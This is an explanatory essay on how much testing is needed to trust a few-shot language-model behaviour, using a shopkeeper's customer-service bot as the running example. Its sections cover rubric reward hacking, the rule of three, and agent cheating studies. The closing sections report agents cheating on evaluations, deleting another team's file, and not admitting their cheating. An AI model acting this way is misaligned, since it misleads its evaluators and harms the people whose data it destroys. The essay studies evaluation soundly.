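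A judge can apply its rubric perfectly and still reward the wrong things if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred a trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they compared overall quality without it. The rubric had omitted some aspects of quality, such as concision and factual precision. Stronger checking reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the rubric varies during training. It also scores the model's answers with a stronger judge every 20 steps. A growing gap between this judge's scores and the training judge's is a sign of over-optimisation, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one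 judge is more generous.

The best evidence that fresh expert feedback helps during training comes from an experiment with fine-tuned judges. Ye and Benton took the judge from each successive round and used it to retrain the original Qwen model from the beginning. The first judge was fine-tuned on expert critiques of only the original model's stories, and training with it did not recover the full gain. The second and third were also fine-tuned on critiques of stories written partway through training, and training with either one recovered the full gain.

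The shopkeeper could do something similar on a small scale by training a trial model against her first judge, reading a varied sample of the model's replies, and writing down what is wrong with the ones the judge overrates. If the judge gives higher scores to replies that apologise, for example, the trial model may apologise several times to a customer who only asked when the shop opens.

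## Reliability: how much testing a few-shot behaviour needs

However the shopkeeper uses her few examples, she has to decide whether the model can answer customers unsupervised. If it scores 99% on average and she gets 100 complaints a day, it will send about one bad reply a day, and the average doesn't show whether that reply is slightly curt or dangerous. She will need far more examples to check that the behaviour rarely fails than the five that may be enough to teach it.

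### Average scores and consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, meaning that the models took actions with software tools instead of only writing text. One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. They ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

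(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two has an average score of 80% and a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same average but a consistency of only 0.36. The shopkeeper could work with the first agent by handling the two kinds of complaint it fails on, but she could not predict which complaints the second agent would get wrong.

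Consistency was low in all 15 models, which ranged from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Many models still did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, though the newest models broke the rules much less often. The researchers left these violations out of their overall reliability score so that a good average couldn't hide rare but severe harm. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, and the researchers used only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

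### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each complaint with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shopkeeper wants enough tests that a model with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Conversely, after n tests without a failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

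| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The formula doesn't include the number of training examples. It is the earlier bound for learning from a list of rules, with only one rule on the list. A good prior can shorten the list a learner has to choose from, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed unless the tester counts the prior as evidence that the model works.

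Reading 3,000 replies at two minutes each would take the shopkeeper 100 hours. To have a good chance of passing, the model must also fail considerably less often than the limit allows. A model that fails once in 3,000 complaints has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

Testing of this kind cannot practically show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers therefore need evidence about how the parts work and how they can fail.

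Many safety tests of language models have far fewer than 3,000 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a perfect score on a test of that size should change the odds between two possible failure rates. It divides the odds that a model fails 1% of the time, rather than 0.5%, by about 14. It divides the odds that a model fails once in 1,000 times, rather than once in 2,000, by only 1.3. A test of this size therefore provides almost no evidence about rare failures, even though it provides good evidence about common ones.

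Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 runs each, typically neither the original nor the fine-tuned model failed. Both failure rates were therefore probably below 0.15%, but that wasn't enough to tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

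Their more efficient method, ALE, measures how fine-tuning changed the probability of each next token, then shifts those probabilities in the opposite direction until the model fails often. From those failures, it estimates how quickly the failure rate falls as the model returns to normal. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from at most about 1,000 labelled runs. But it needs full access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and the tester must define the failure in advance, so it would not find a kind of bad reply that the shopkeeper hadn't thought of.

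A tester can also choose harder tests. In Kaur's illustration, a dangerous model fails a test 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails it 10% of the time. A single pass then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. With ordinary prompts, which the dangerous model fails 1 time in 1,000 and the acceptable one 1 time in 2,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 passes in a row. The percentages in the illustration are invented, and a tester seldom knows the real ones. The failure rate on deliberately difficult complaints also isn't the rate customers will experience.

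### Tests from the same narrow source

The rule of three applies only if the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of cases the model will handle in use. Suppose the shopkeeper writes 60 complaints and runs each one 50 times, for 3,000 tests in total. If the model always mishandles certain kinds of complaint, the repeats add no information and she effectively has 60 tests. If none of them fail, she can conclude only that the model mishandles fewer than about 5% of the complaints she might have written.

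Repeats are still useful for judging a particular complaint. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled a Llama model with 8 billion weights 20 times on each of a set of harmful requests. The verdict from a single response differed from the majority verdict of the 20 on about 7.5% of the requests. Using three responses reduced this to about 5%. But a handful of repeats will usually miss very rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output that occurs once in a million responses, which a tester sampling ten responses per prompt will almost certainly miss.

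A narrow source of tests is a more serious problem than repetition. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a cow detector whose training and test pictures all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass, get an excellent score and then fail to recognise a cow on sand. Testing it on more pictures of fields would make the tester more confident without revealing this failure.

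The shopkeeper would make this mistake if she asked a model to write 3,000 variations on her five example complaints. Suppose none of them involves an injury, while 1% of real complaints do. If the model passes every test, she can say that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of complaints like those. She knows nothing about the rest, so her limit for all complaints is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

which is 11 times what she might have claimed. Further tests from the same source could never bring it below 1%.

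Her archive of 40,000 old emails is a much better source. Many of the staff's replies may be wrong, so they are poor training data, but she can test the model on the customers' complaints, which are real. Three thousand emails drawn at random would include about 30 injuries. If the model handles all 30 correctly, she can be confident only that it fails on fewer than about 10% of injuries. To lower that limit to 1%, she needs the model to handle 299 injury complaints without a failure, and the whole archive contains about 400. A large set of poor-quality data can therefore still be valuable for testing after a few clean examples have replaced it in training.

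### Extra data behind few-shot results

A result that appears to come from five examples may depend on many more, because researchers have often chosen the prompt's wording, the examples and the settings by comparing alternatives on a large set of labelled cases. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when researchers can use only the few examples to make these choices.

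One method they tried was cross-validation, in which the researcher sets aside some of the examples and tests the model on them after it has learned from the rest. With five examples, set aside one at a time, the shopkeeper would get at most five right or wrong answers for each prompt, too few to tell a good prompt from a fair one. Perez and colleagues found that prompts chosen this way were barely better than randomly chosen ones, and much worse than those chosen with a large labelled set. When they used only the few examples to choose the settings of ADAPET, a leading few-shot method of the time, its performance fell by 2% to 10% across eight tasks.

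Some current work relies on extra data, although researchers usually disclose this. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found their best single mathematics problem through a search that involved training on all 1,209. Such results show how little data a model can learn from, but they don't show that someone with only that much data could get the same result. There doesn't seem to be a recent survey of how common the practice is.

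Choosing the prompt with the best test score also tends to inflate that prompt's score. Suppose the shopkeeper tries 20 equally good prompts, each with an 80% chance of handling any complaint correctly. On a dozen test complaints, each prompt has a 7% chance of a perfect score, but if the prompts' mistakes are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the 20 gets one. If she picks that prompt, she will think she has found an excellent one.

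She can avoid this by testing the chosen prompt on fresh complaints. If she uses the same complaints to choose among the 20 prompts and to test the winner, she needs about 6,000 tests without a failure, instead of 3,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Every later change to the prompt is another choice, and if she makes it after looking at the test results, the same test set becomes weaker evidence that the new prompt is reliable.

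### Testing whether a model meets unseen requirements

So far, a failure has meant one bad reply, judged by a single standard for every complaint. In practice the shopkeeper has many requirements, some much stricter than others, and she can't list them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's Aligned-PAC learning framework deals with this situation. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee behind the earlier bound on training examples.

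In this framework, each requirement has a loss that measures failure, a range of situations in which it applies, and a threshold for how much failure is acceptable. The shopkeeper might require that replies about late parcels include a tracking link, with up to 5% of failures allowed. Another requirement might be that complaints about injuries go to a manager, with at most 0.1% of failures. The aim is to minimise

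P(average loss on a requirement > its threshold)

for a requirement drawn at random from everything she wants. The model gets no credit for doing better than a threshold, so perfect tracking links can't make up for mishandled injuries. A requirement about a rare situation can also count as much as one about a common situation.

The model trains on some of the requirements, and the tester checks whether it also meets others it hasn't seen. Baines and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on charter clauses that no training example had demonstrated. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua worked out how large such a test needs to be.

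They first measure the size of each violation. If a requirement allows 5% failures and the model fails 25% of the time, the violation is 0.20 and its square is 0.04. A requirement that the model meets counts as zero. They average these squares over all requirements, and separately over the training requirements, and call the difference the misalignment gap. To estimate it, the tester draws N new requirements and tests the model on k fresh examples of each. The tester also draws N times from the training requirements, with k fresh examples each time. To get the gap right to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

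N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is ln 80, or 4.382. N is therefore 8 × 4.382/0.01, which rounds up to 3,506 new requirements. With k = 10 and two sets of tests, the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

The permitted error has two sources. Sampling only 3,506 requirements can put each average off by √(4.382/(2 × 3,506)) = 0.025, and using only ten examples per requirement can add 1/(4 × 10) = 0.025. Each average can therefore be off by 0.05, and the difference between them by 0.1.

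An error of 0.1 can correspond to large violations, because the violations are squared. A model that met every training requirement but exceeded every other threshold by 31 percentage points would have a gap of only 0.096, so its estimated gap could be zero even after 70,120 tests. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient estimator, which tests most requirements very roughly and only a few in detail. The number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they proved that no method can improve on that rate in general. But the constants in their proof are large, so the estimator would need about 4 million examples at ε = 0.1. It needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

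A third procedure is closer to what the shopkeeper could manage. She draws requirements at random, tests each on a batch of examples, and accepts the model only if it stays within every threshold. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 2,100 tests, a pass gives her 95% confidence that the model exceeds the threshold by more than 10 percentage points on at most 10% of requirements. This again follows from the rule of three, but with twice as many requirements, because a batch of 35 is only guaranteed to have about a 50% chance of catching such a violation.

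However, a margin of 10 points is far too loose for injuries. Narrowing it to one point would take 3,466 examples per requirement, or about 208,000 in all. The procedure can also reject a good model. If every threshold is below 1 in 35, a single failure in any batch is enough to reject the model. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would then pass all 60 batches just 12% of the time.

These guarantees hold for any model, however it was trained, as long as the tester doesn't use the results to change or select it. The hardest assumption to meet is that the tester can draw requirements independently from a distribution that reflects what people want. The shopkeeper could perhaps write 40 requirements, but not 3,506, and many of the later ones would be near-copies of the earlier ones. She is also likely to overlook some requirements, such as what to do when the customer is a child.

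Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI system generate the requirements, though that system may share blind spots with the model under test. They leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it will meet the others. Their theorems therefore provide a way to check whether a few-shot behaviour has generalised, but they don't give a reason to expect that it will.

### How often current agents fail

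The failure rates of today's leading agents show how far current systems are from a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They aren't evidence for or against few-shot learning, because developers trained these agents on vast amounts of data. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The table combines figures from both sources for eight of the 20 models.

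| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate is eight times 1 in 1,000. The figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but failures this common are easy to find. An agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 72 independent runs. Scenarios that offer a shortcut probably lead to more cheating than everyday work does.

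The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to a Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats its figures as lower limits because the model that reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts. Asking the agents could not replace checking the runs, because the agents didn't reliably admit what they had done.

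The measured failure rate also depends on who checks and how. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 3.4% of successful runs. These audits covered different models and counted differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a low failure rate may partly reflect a lenient check. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also warns that the choice of tasks and judge can change which agent looks best.

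The acceptable failure rate depends on whether anyone reads the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. The shopkeeper could therefore begin by having the model draft replies for her staff to approve. Each draft is also a test on a real complaint, so at 100 complaints a day she would have 3,000 tests in a month, if her staff read the drafts carefully and she doesn't change the prompt.
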